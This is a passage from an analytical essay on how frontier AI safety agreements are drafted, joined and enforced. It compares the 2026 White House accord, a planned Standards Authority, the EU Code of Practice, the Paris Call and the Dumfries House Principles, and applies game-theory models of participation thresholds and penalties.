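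These arguments omit some weaknesses of governments. Governments know less about the models than the companies do, and they move slowly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress and the lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, Duball reported. Companies can lobby the officials who write the law, so having Washington draft the rules does not remove their influence. A national law also cannot bind a developer that operates entirely in another country, and rules that could would face the same difficulties as the global institution.

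### How the threat of a law changes what companies offer

Companies often write their own rules because they expect the government to write worse ones. The economists Segerson and Miceli (1998) worked out what this threat produces in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator offers an industry an agreement, and if the talks fail, the legislature imposes a law with probability p. The industry accepts if

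cost of the agreement ≤ p × cost of the law

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the law would require ten weeks of testing before each release. Each week costs the industry 1 unit under an agreement and 1.2 under the law because of the extra paperwork, so the law would cost 12 units. If the law has an even chance of passing, the industry expects to lose 6 units without an agreement, so it will agree to up to six weeks of testing. The regulator expects five weeks without an agreement, so it will accept no less than that. They settle between five and six weeks, depending on who bargains better. If the law has only a 10 per cent chance, they settle between 1 and 1.2 weeks.

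So a weak threat produces a weak agreement. Segerson and Miceli concluded that voluntary agreements could improve or worsen environmental quality, depending on the threat, each side's bargaining power and what it costs the government to raise money.

The example assumes that every week of testing is equally useful, which matters for AI. If it takes eight weeks to find the dangerous behaviour, a guaranteed five or six weeks are useless, and the public would do better to refuse the agreement and take a 50% chance of getting ten. A regulator worried about a particular hazard should find out how much precaution it requires before accepting a compromise.

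Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) looked at the same bargain from the industry's side in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, people who want a law must first spend money organising a campaign. Companies can prevent a campaign by voluntarily doing just enough that it would not be worth the cost. Suppose the public values each week of testing at 2, the law would require ten weeks, and a campaign costs 8. If the companies offer six weeks, a campaign could gain only four more, worth 8, which is no more than it costs, so nobody starts one. If a campaign costs only 2, the companies must offer nine weeks to prevent it.

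Maxwell and colleagues also used membership of conservation groups to gauge the threat of regulation in American industry, and found that a greater threat led firms to release less toxic chemical waste. Companies and the public can both gain from this because they avoid a political fight. But companies stop making improvements once the public loses interest, and when that happens depends on how easily people can organise rather than on how large the danger is.

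The prospect of a law can also weaken voluntary action. In *Quality Leadership When Regulatory Standards Are Forthcoming*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000) modelled a leading firm that commits to a quality level before the regulator sets a minimum standard. The firm chooses a lower quality than it otherwise would, because that leads the regulator to set a weaker standard. An AI developer could similarly decide against waiting 60 days between training a model and using it, because officials may then conclude that every developer can wait 90.

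In the United States, the threat of regulation was fairly weak in September 2026. According to Duball, President Trump opposed federal AI legislation and Congress was deadlocked. By the first week of December, Congress had three serious bills before it, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

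- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions. It would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, which makes it the first of these bills to deal directly with pacing.

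Only the SAFE AI Act had support from both parties. If it passed, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The economic models suggest that companies sure the law is coming would have little reason to act early, since doing so could do little to prevent it. They might still act if it earned them some credit, such as faster approval. Legislators who want precautions during the 18 months would have to provide that incentive.

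### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is hard to classify as bottom-up or top-down. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government had been negotiating voluntary standards for the release of advanced models since at least the start of July, after an executive order in June. The President hosted the signing and published the document. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that the company leaders had drafted the list of principles, Scribner and colleagues reported. So the companies seem to have written the rules, while the government provided the occasion for signing them.

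Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the accord, which is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into systems in unintended ways.
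2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

This is a sensible way to run a company that wants to be careful, but it is weaker as an agreement among rivals. The company designs the controls, employs the internal team, hires the auditor and appoints the board committee. The reports go to its own board, so they do little to reassure a competitor that is deciding whether to hold back. All four layers concern how well a company manages its risks, and none specifies how much risk is too much or requires a company to slow down.

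The September document had no dates. On 3 December, officials from the government's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them:

| Deadline | What each company undertook to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for its technical controls |
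| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

Dates make the accord much easier to judge, since by New Year's Day anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan noted that the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The standards due in January are internal, so the six companies could each adopt different ones. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting, so a company whose committee first meets in March will not have broken its word.

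The meeting took place the same week the new bills appeared. Companies may have been trying to head off a law, but the administration had its own reasons to show that the accord works, since it prefers the accord to legislation. The timing alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Opinions of the accord depend largely on what people compare it with. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the framework in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, with other questions still open. That seems fair compared with having no common standard. Duball described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, and a stopgap can last a long time if it removes the pressure for something better. According to Mascellino, the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn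 the measures into law, but they set no date or condition for this. By contrast, the companies that made the 2023 commitments intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on a more ambitious scheme, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times reported that the idea came from the industry-funded body that Hassabis proposed in July. That body was meant to test the most powerful systems before release, which would take skilled staff and a great deal of computing power.

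According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the new body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not explained what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, and in that sense the industry regulates itself. But the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. FINRA can fine or expel them, and expulsion usually puts a broker out of business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Without compulsory membership and government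 oversight, FINRA would be a trade association with good technical staff.

The three companies apparently understood this. They first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan. Their preference for oversight does not fit the simple view that companies regulate themselves to keep the government out. Oversight would have made their promises more credible to each other and might have extended the rules to competitors that had not volunteered. It might also have protected the leading companies from those competitors, as Gomez fears, and they could have asked for it for either reason.

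A private authority could still be useful, especially for the accord. The six signatories promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but nobody had yet settled what an AI auditor must know, what it must have access to or how independent it must be. If the Authority opens in 2027, it will certify auditors after the companies have chosen theirs. A strict Authority would then have to reject auditors its own founders had hired.

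### The European code

The European Union instead tied a voluntary code to binding law. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how to meet duties that the AI Act imposes on every company that places general-purpose AI models on the European market. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from about a thousand participants, including AI developers, civil society groups and academics. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

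A developer that signs this chapter agrees to write a safety framework, assess the severe risks of its models and decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. It should go ahead with a model only if the risks fall within that level. It must also report serious incidents by set deadlines, for example within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

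A company that refuses to sign must still show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gave the Commission these powers over general-purpose models from August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply.

In 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A year later, both Meta and xAI signed the White House accord in full. These two cases are limited evidence, because the companies had several objections to the European rules, including some about copyright. But rivals learn less from a signature when it has no legal consequences.

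The European arrangement solves the problem of coverage within Europe and gives outsiders a representative that can impose fines. Companies still write some of the rules, because each developer defines its own levels of acceptable risk, although the Commission can challenge them. The Act also applies less clearly to models that a company uses only internally, because its duties attach to models that reach the market. This gap is serious if the main danger comes from models that speed up AI research before anyone sells them.

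| | White House accord | Standards Authority | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts it | Company leaders, by Zuckerberg's account | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Independent experts, for the European Commission |
| What it covers | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Testing, incident reports and certified auditors, as planned | Risk assessment, acceptable risk, security and incident reports |
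| Whom it binds | Six signatories, in Trump's word "morally" | Unsettled | Signatories, while the Act binds those that refuse |
| Who enforces it | Each company's own board | Unsettled | The European Commission, with fines |

A third party can also write the rules. In December 2026 several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, signed the Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted them. A neutral drafter can include interests that companies would leave out, but companies lose little by accepting its text because it cannot fine anyone.

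### Who should write which part

The evidence for letting companies write their own rules and the arguments for government rules largely concern different decisions. The experiments suggest that people are more likely to follow a rule they helped choose, and the companies know most about how to test their models. Neither point is a reason to let companies decide how much risk the public should bear, whether a reckless rival may stay outside the agreement, or what happens to a company that cheats.

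A government could set the level of acceptable risk, apply it to every developer and penalize violations, while the companies propose the tests and revise them as models change. FINRA works roughly like this, and the European code comes close. Congress could require every frontier developer to use a certified auditor, let the Standards Authority certify the auditors, and give a federal agency the power to reject the Authority's rules. The three founders, which asked for federal oversight, would no longer have final control over the rules.

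Such a law could take years to pass, and the companies can agree on tests and auditors before then. They should write those agreements so that a regulator can adopt them later, with published standards, audit reports that outsiders can read, and an expiry date. An agreement with no expiry date gives its members a reason to argue, whenever a bill comes up, that the problem is already solved.

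## Setting how many developers must join

Whoever writes an agreement must decide how many developers have to join before any of them starts taking precautions. If the number is too low, rivals outside the agreement benefit from the members' precautions without taking any themselves, but if it is too high, a single refusal can keep the agreement from taking effect.

### How large a group will hold together

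Economists first studied this problem in cartels. When some sellers hold back output to raise the price, sellers outside the cartel get the higher price too, and can sell as much as they like. *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) treats a cartel as stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Because no third party can enforce treaties between countries, Barrett studied them in a similar way in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

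Suppose each of six firms can take a precaution that costs it 5 and gives every firm, including itself, a benefit of 2.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All six together get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 21 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 28 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| 6 | 7 | – | 42 |

The agreement is stable with three members. If one leaves, the other two would each lose 1 by carrying on, so they stop too, and the firm that left gets 0 instead of 1. An outsider gets 6 and would get only 3 as the fourth member. Half the firms therefore take the precaution, and the industry gets half of what it could have had. The payoffs don't determine which three firms join. Each would much rather stay outside, so all six may wait for the others to go first.

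In this example the stable size is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up, however many firms there are. With sixty firms, three would still take the precaution, and the industry would get a twentieth of the possible gain. Barrett used more elaborate models and also found that agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource, so it helps that there are few frontier developers.

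### Making every signature count

A minimum participation rule changes what a firm gets by refusing. If the agreement takes effect only when all six have joined, a firm that stays out gets 0 instead of a free ride, and a firm that joins gets 7. Treaties often have such a rule. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed 11 ratifications and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2017, *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*). A convention on the north-east Atlantic needed every negotiating party.

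The rule's weakness is that the other firms may not stick to it after one refuses, because the remaining five can still gain from a smaller agreement. The refuser may be counting on that. With six firms, the rule still works. The five could not sustain a new agreement among all of them, for reasons explained below, so they would form one with three members. The refuser would then get 6, which is less than the 7 it gets by joining.

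With five firms, full membership pays only 5 each. A refuser gets 6 if three of the others go ahead without it, so the rule fails if the rest would settle for three. Working upwards from small groups in this way gives an uneven pattern:

| Firms in the industry | Each gets if all join | A refuser gets if the rest settle | Does a rule of "all or nothing" hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 (three go ahead) | No |
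| 6 | 7 | 6 (three go ahead) | Yes |
| 7 | 9 | 12 (six go ahead) | No |
| 8 | 11 | 12 (six go ahead) | No |
| 9 | 13 | 12 (six go ahead) | Yes |

Real developers do not know these payoffs precisely enough for an agreement to depend on the difference between six firms and seven. A firm deciding whether to refuse to join also has to guess what the others would do next. In the five-firm case, refusing benefits the firm only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that three others would carry on. A group that can credibly threaten to abandon the agreement needs no other penalty to get its last members to join.

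Economists disagree about how to assume the remaining firms will respond when others leave. *Cooperation, Stability and Self-enforcement* (Chander and Tulkens, 2005) contrasts the cartel test, which considers one firm leaving or joining at a time, with coalitional stability, which also considers whether several firms could do better by leaving together. If everyone else stops cooperating when a group leaves, full membership in the six-firm example passes this stricter test too. Three firms that left and cooperated only with each other would get 1 each instead of 7.

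A rule of six can also fail by accident. Suppose each firm means to join, but has a 10 per cent chance of failing to do so because its board objects or its chief executive is replaced. All six then join only 53 per cent of the time. A rule of five would take effect 89 per cent of the time, but it gives one firm an incentive to stay out on purpose, since a lone outsider gets 10. Designers can reduce the risk of accidents without creating that incentive by keeping the rule at six and giving a firm that misses the deadline more time to join.

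### Whether people will carry a free rider

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl tested this reasoning in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). Participants in groups of four each had 20 points to keep or put into a common pot. They first chose whether to join an institution that would make its members contribute everything. Those who wanted to join then voted on whether to form the institution, and a single vote against blocked it.

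In one version, each point in the pot paid 0.4 points to every player, so three players could gain by forming an institution. Before a small fee, each member would get 24 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, and the player outside would get 44. In another version, each point paid 0.65, and two members were enough to gain. Theory predicts that players would accept these partial institutions. The groups often formed institutions, which raised contributions and earnings, but players were unwilling to form one that would leave someone free riding.

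This means a small club of careful developers may never form, even if it would benefit its members. It also strengthens a minimum participation rule, because a firm has more reason to join if it expects the others to refuse to let it free-ride. In a real five-firm industry, firms might refuse out of resentment even when self-interest would not lead them to. But companies may be less prone to resentment than students in a laboratory, and a board that turned down a gain of 1 because a rival would get 6 would have to explain this to its shareholders.

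Joining must also commit a developer to keeping the agreement. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013), players who joined an agreement paid a deposit, which they got back only if they contributed. According to Han and colleagues, contributions were substantial when the deposit was high enough, but the experiment tested only one deposit size and charged nothing for setting up the agreement. In the six-firm example, a member that secretly skips the precaution saves 5 but loses its own benefit of 2, so any deposit above 3 would remove the incentive to skip it.

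### Who does the organising, and how much support to demand

Somebody has to draft the text, pay the lawyers and chase the signatures. *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation* includes that cost in a population game:

1. A proposer pays to set up an agreement and asks the rest of its group to promise a contribution.
2. If enough players promise, the group goes ahead. If too few do, the proposer refuses to take part and everybody gets nothing.
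3. A player that promised and did not contribute must compensate the others.

Cooperation became common when organising took few resources compared with contributing. The best number of promises to demand was higher when contributions yielded less and when organising took more resources. When agreements lasted several rounds, proposers could overlook some broken promises in short agreements but did better by being strict in long ones.

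Players who accept agreements and keep their word without organising any do slightly better than these proposers. Because players imitate those who do better, the proposers disappear, and defectors then take over. *Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2017) compared this personalised system with one in which a central organiser approaches everybody and splits the cost among those who accept. Joining is still voluntary. In groups of five, with four acceptances required, the population consisted of proposers 42 per cent of the time under the personalised system. Under the central one, it consisted of players who accept and contribute 97 per cent of the time.

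The central system works only with a demanding threshold. When organising costs almost nothing, accepting and contributing is risk-dominant over staying out if

N − F + 1 < r

where N is the size of the group, F is the number that must join, and r is the factor by which a contribution grows before everyone shares it. This is a simplified form of the paper's condition. In the published example, N is 5 and r is 3, so a threshold of four passes and a threshold of three does not. In the six-firm example, a contribution of 5 produces 12 in total, so r is 2.4 and at least five firms must join.

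That answer is looser than the rule of six, and probably too loose for AI. The model keeps forming new groups from a population of 100, so a player that stays out often lands in a group where too few others join, and gets nothing. The frontier developers are a single group that hardly changes, so a developer that stayed out would get its 10 every time if five others had agreed to join without it.

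The case for a central organiser is more convincing. Anthropic, for example, pays for its evaluators by itself, while a rival can wait to see what Anthropic learns. A shared body that charged every member for the evaluators would remove the advantage of waiting. It could also offer members a benefit that outsiders do not get. Han and colleagues found in earlier work that restricting outsiders' access to the common benefit led to better results than refusing to cooperate whenever somebody stayed out, especially in larger groups. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) similarly treats participation as no less important than compliance.

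An AI developer that stays out of a safety agreement still benefits if the agreement lowers the risk of catastrophe. Members could keep shared testing tools or joint research to themselves, but withholding warnings from outsiders would be foolish, because an outsider that doesn't know about a dangerous flaw endangers members too. Competition law also limits how far established companies can go in shutting others out.

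### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and notes that others could still add their names. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, now including the United Kingdom and Japan, but only nine companies, with Sakana AI no longer among them.

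The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Of the six companies in the White House accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris. Several other signatories, such as the video-avatar company Synthesia, are not competing to build the most capable general models, so the total of ten signatures is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the Call covers.

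The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc pointed out that they set no shared limits on risk.

The Call has no minimum participation rule and did not need one. If it required a precaution as burdensome as the one in the six-firm example, joining would not be worthwhile with only two of the six accord companies taking part. OpenAI and Anthropic signed without Google, which suggests they did not expect the Call to slow them down much.

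### Who agreed to the Dumfries House Principles

An even more basic problem with the Dumfries House Principles is that outsiders cannot tell who the members are. The Ditchley Foundation published the ten principles on 4 December, after confidential talks. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, counted five companies among the signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists those five, along with Amazon, only as companies whose people contributed. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reported that there is no list of signatories.

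| Company | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | Signed | Named as contributors |
| Google | Did not sign | Named as a contributor |
| Nvidia, Amazon | Not on the published lists | Named as contributors |
| Meta, xAI | Not on the published lists | Not named |
| Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face | Signed | Not named |
| Chinese developers | None on the published lists | None named |

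A company missing from the right-hand column may still have contributed, because the Foundation also mentioned "other major technology companies" without naming them.

Most of the principles are broad, such as that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" and that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". A more specific one, according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health and justice. No organisation checks whether companies comply, and the Foundation said explicitly that it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

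The guidelines acknowledge "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), so rivals may learn a little more from them about one another's views. But the guidelines cannot support a threshold, because a developer that promised to hold back once five others had accepted "prudence at the frontier" could not tell whether five had done so, or what they had accepted.

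### The developers who are missing

No Chinese developer is on either Paris list, and an agreement that depended on one joining would face deep suspicion. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said the American executives called for a slowdown in September because they wanted to keep dominating the market. Some American critics had made much the same argument.

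How much an absent developer matters depends on the precaution. In the six-firm example, each firm's precaution helps by itself. If there are two more developers that never join, the original six still get 7 each by cooperating, and the two outsiders get 12 each. Protecting one's own models from thieves or testing them for a tendency to escape is partly like this, because each careful developer removes one possible source of disaster.

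Outsiders do more damage if they also take business from the members. Suppose each outsider costs every member 1. With eight developers, two of which will never join, each member of a group of three would now lose 4, and joining becomes worthwhile only when there are five members. If each outsider costs every member 4, each member would lose 1 even if all six willing developers signed. A short delay by developers with a long lead might be closer to the first case, and an open-ended pause with rivals close behind would be closer to the second.

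Some precautions are worth nothing unless every developer takes them. Suppose each of six developers pays 5 and gets 12 back, but only if all six pay. No member has a reason to free ride, because a developer that left would lose the benefit too. But if one developer will never join, the other five would waste their money by paying.

Restraint about a dangerous ability comes close to this when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run or alter it. Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Paris signatories acknowledged the danger of removing safeguards but promised shutdown mechanisms only for operations "within their control",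 which excludes downloaded copies. An open-weight developer that joins an agreement late also contributes less than a closed one, because its earlier models stay in circulation.

A simple count of developers is therefore a poor threshold. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. An AI agreement could similarly require members that together control a certain share of the computing power used for training, and could also name particular rivals that must join. But a developer whose membership is needed to meet the threshold can demand concessions for joining. After the United States pulled out of Kyoto, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which gave Russia a strong bargaining position.

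If every precaution depended on a Chinese developer joining, that developer, and probably the Chinese government, could veto improvements that the others could make without it. It makes more sense to require Chinese participation only for precautions that would fail without it. Members could secure their model weights and share incident reports immediately, but agree to begin a long pause only after named Chinese developers had accepted the same terms and the others could check that they were complying.

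### A small strict club or a broad weak one

In the six-firm example, three firms that take the full precaution produce a total gain of 21. If all six instead adopt a diluted version, which costs the firm adopting it 1 and gives every firm 0.4, they produce only 8.4. An agreement among all six does more good than one among three only if it requires more than half of the full precaution from each member. Diluting the precaution also does not make it easier to keep, because it still costs each firm two and a half times what that firm gets back from its own effort. Broad agreements usually last by requiring things that the members would have done anyway.

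In climate economics, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that splitting the world's countries into smaller groups does not help, but negotiating only with the twenty or so largest emitters does, even if they end up with two or three competing treaties. For AI, this favours inviting developers based on their capability, not their nationality or willingness to attend a summit.

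The members of a small club may refuse to accept limits that benefit outsiders who don't accept them, as players did in the experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues. A group of leading companies that restricts its own output also looks more like a cartel than an open declaration does. A broad declaration can still be useful for settling definitions or setting up a channel for warnings, where having many members matters more than having strict terms. It becomes harmful if companies cite the number of signatories as a reason not to negotiate anything stricter.

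For precautions that take a lot of time, it is better to start with a strict agreement among the closest rivals. It takes effect only when all of them have joined, and others can join later on the same terms. The planned Standards Authority has three founders. In the six-firm example, three members are just enough to make a precaution costing 5 worthwhile, but a precaution costing 7 would need a fourth.

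## Attaching penalties to a promise

A developer that has joined an agreement can gain most by breaking it after its rivals have slowed down, so some members will need more than goodwill to keep their word. A designer could penalise every developer that acts unsafely, or only those that promised to act safely and did not (an opt-in penalty). Han and colleagues built their 2021 model of voluntary commitments to compare the two.

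### Five responses to an agreement

In the AI race described earlier, a safe developer moves one step per round, an unsafe one moves 1.5, and an unsafe winner loses everything with probability p_r. This model adds a stage before the race in which each of the two developers chooses whether to promise to act safely in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both promise. The labels in brackets are from the paper and stand for "always safe" (AS), "always unsafe" (AU) and the punisher (PS).

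| Developer | Promises? | If both promised | If either refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise-keeper (AS-in) | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Punisher (PS) | Yes | Safe, and punishes a cheat | Unsafe |
| Cheat (AU-in) | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open risk-taker (AU-out) | No | – | Unsafe |
| Careful outsider (AS-out) | No | – | Safe |

Making a promise reduces a developer's payoff by ε in every round, because the developer gives up other choices. Punishment slows down a developer that breaks its promise. In one version of the model, the wronged rival punishes the cheat and also loses some speed. In the other, an outside institution such as the European Union punishes the cheat and the rival loses nothing, so the model doesn't need a separate type of developer that punishes.

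Nobody punishes a developer that openly takes risks, but it still loses something by refusing to promise safety, because a rival that was willing to promise will now race against it. That rival is equally fast, so the open risk-taker can expect only half the prize, whereas a cheat that goes unpunished takes the whole prize from a promise-keeper. The agreement therefore works partly because developers willing to promise don't hold back against those that refuse.

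### What punishment does to the race

The exact payoffs come from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper that models punishment without promises. In that model, punishment can mean reporting a rival to the authorities or the press, or refusing to work with it. Nobody is punished in the first round because nobody has yet seen a breach. After that, the cheat and the punisher both move at their reduced speeds, and the first to complete 100 steps wins the prize. A developer's speed can fall to zero, in which case it never finishes.

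In both cases below, punishment slows the cheat from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5. The earnings use the same prize and market as before, with a disaster risk of 0.6.

| | Punisher slowed from 1 to 0.7 | Punisher slowed from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher would finish after | 142 rounds | Never |
| Cheat would finish after | 198 rounds | 198 rounds |
| Punisher earns per round | 71.5 | −1.0 |
| Cheat earns per round | 1.7 | 21.8 |

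A punisher can give up almost half its speed and still beat the cheat, because it only needs a speed of a little over 0.5 to win. When punishing slows the punisher only a little, it earns more from a cheat than the 51 it would get from an honest partner, since it no longer shares the prize. A real agreement that rewarded punishers this way would tempt members to accuse one another falsely, so someone other than the accuser should decide whether a breach took place.

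When punishing a cheat stops the punisher's own progress, the cheat wins, but slowly. A lone cheat among punishers is still worse off for cheating, because it gets 21.8 instead of the 51 it could have had by keeping its promise. But a lone punisher among cheats loses 1 per round, while the cheats earn 30.8 from each other.

### Results in each zone

Han and colleagues let all five types compete by imitation and compared the result with a population in which punishers target every unsafe developer.

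| Risk of disaster | Penalties on every unsafe developer | Opt-in penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation zone (below about 0.33) | If punishing is cheap and effective, many developers act safely, though they would earn more by taking risks | Open risk-takers prevail |
| Lower part of the dilemma zone | If punishing is costly, many developers stay unsafe | Punishers prevail, with some cheats if punishing is costly |
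| Upper part of the dilemma zone, and the compliance zone | Safe developers prevail | Careful outsiders prevail |

The risk-dominance test shows why penalties on everyone go too far when risk is low. At a risk of 0.2, developers earn 61.6 each if they all take risks and 51 if they all play safe. The test adds each strategy's payoff against itself to its payoff against the other strategy. When punishing does little harm to the punisher, a punisher scores 51 + 71.5 = 122.5 and an unsafe developer scores 1.7 + 61.6 = 63.3. Punishers therefore take over and everyone ends up with 51, because the punishment works equally well whether or not the risk justifies it.

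Opt-in penalties avoid this because the punisher has no quarrel with an open risk-taker. When the two meet, both race and earn 77(1 − p_r). Two punishers earn 51 − ε from each other. Agreement therefore spreads at the expense of open risk-taking when

51 − ε > 77(1 − p_r)

With no joining cost, developers promise to be safe when the risk is above 0.338, the same point at which two safe developers begin to earn more than two unsafe ones. Developers drift towards whichever outcome earns them more, without anyone having to estimate the risk in advance. A joining cost of 5 raises the threshold to 0.40, so at risks between 0.338 and 0.40 developers would earn more if they were both safe but refuse to promise.

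At high risks the population acts safely, but it is less clear whether it does so with or without a signed agreement. A population of careful outsiders can resist racers once the risk exceeds 0.665, because the race is then a stag hunt. But at a risk of 0.9, punishers score better than careful outsiders in the risk-dominance test unless promising costs more than about 14.6 per round.

A more serious problem is that the zones don't count harm to the public. In the earlier example, where a disaster harms outsiders as much as a successful unsafe developer gains, safety is better for society above a risk of 0.169. Opt-in penalties still let open risk-takers prevail up to 0.338, so between these two levels penalties on everyone would give a better result. The freedom to decline suits an agreement whose failure would hurt only its members, but with frontier AI people worry most about failures that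 would also hurt outsiders.

### Why some cheats survive

When nobody cheats, promise-keepers, who keep the agreement but don't punish cheats, act the same as punishers and earn the same. They can therefore replace punishers by chance. Economists call them second-order free riders because they leave enforcement to others. Once they are common, a cheat can enter and outcompete them because few punishers remain.

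If punishing slows the punisher only slightly, a single punisher among the cheats earns 71.5 while the cheats earn 30.8 from each other, so they soon copy it. If punishing brings the punisher to a halt, nobody copies it, and the cheats disappear only indirectly. Some stop promising, since a promise lowers their payoff by ε and no longer deceives anyone, and a new group of promise-keepers can then form among the open risk-takers.

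An institution solves part of this problem because its members don't sacrifice speed to punish a cheat. Han and colleagues found that institutional penalties produced much the same pattern across the zones as punishment by rivals, and that weaker penalties reduced unsafe behaviour less in the dilemma zone. One reason may be that, under the payoff rule, a cheat who goes unpunished in the first round and is then slowed only from 1.5 to 1 keeps its half-step lead and wins.

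But institutions need a source of money and authority. A body that depends on its members' fees may hesitate to punish a large member, and the planned Standards Authority will have only three founders.

### Paying developers to join

An institution with a fixed budget must also decide how to divide it between attracting members and making them comply. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* studies this choice in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Before playing, each player chooses whether to join an agreement to cooperate, and if both join, they split its running cost.

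If a budget of 2 per player is spent entirely on punishing breaches, committed cooperation is risk-dominant only when the running cost is below 2. Above that, players do better by refusing to join, and those who refuse cannot be punished. Spending the same budget entirely on rewarding players who keep their commitments raises the limit to 6, because players must join to collect the reward.

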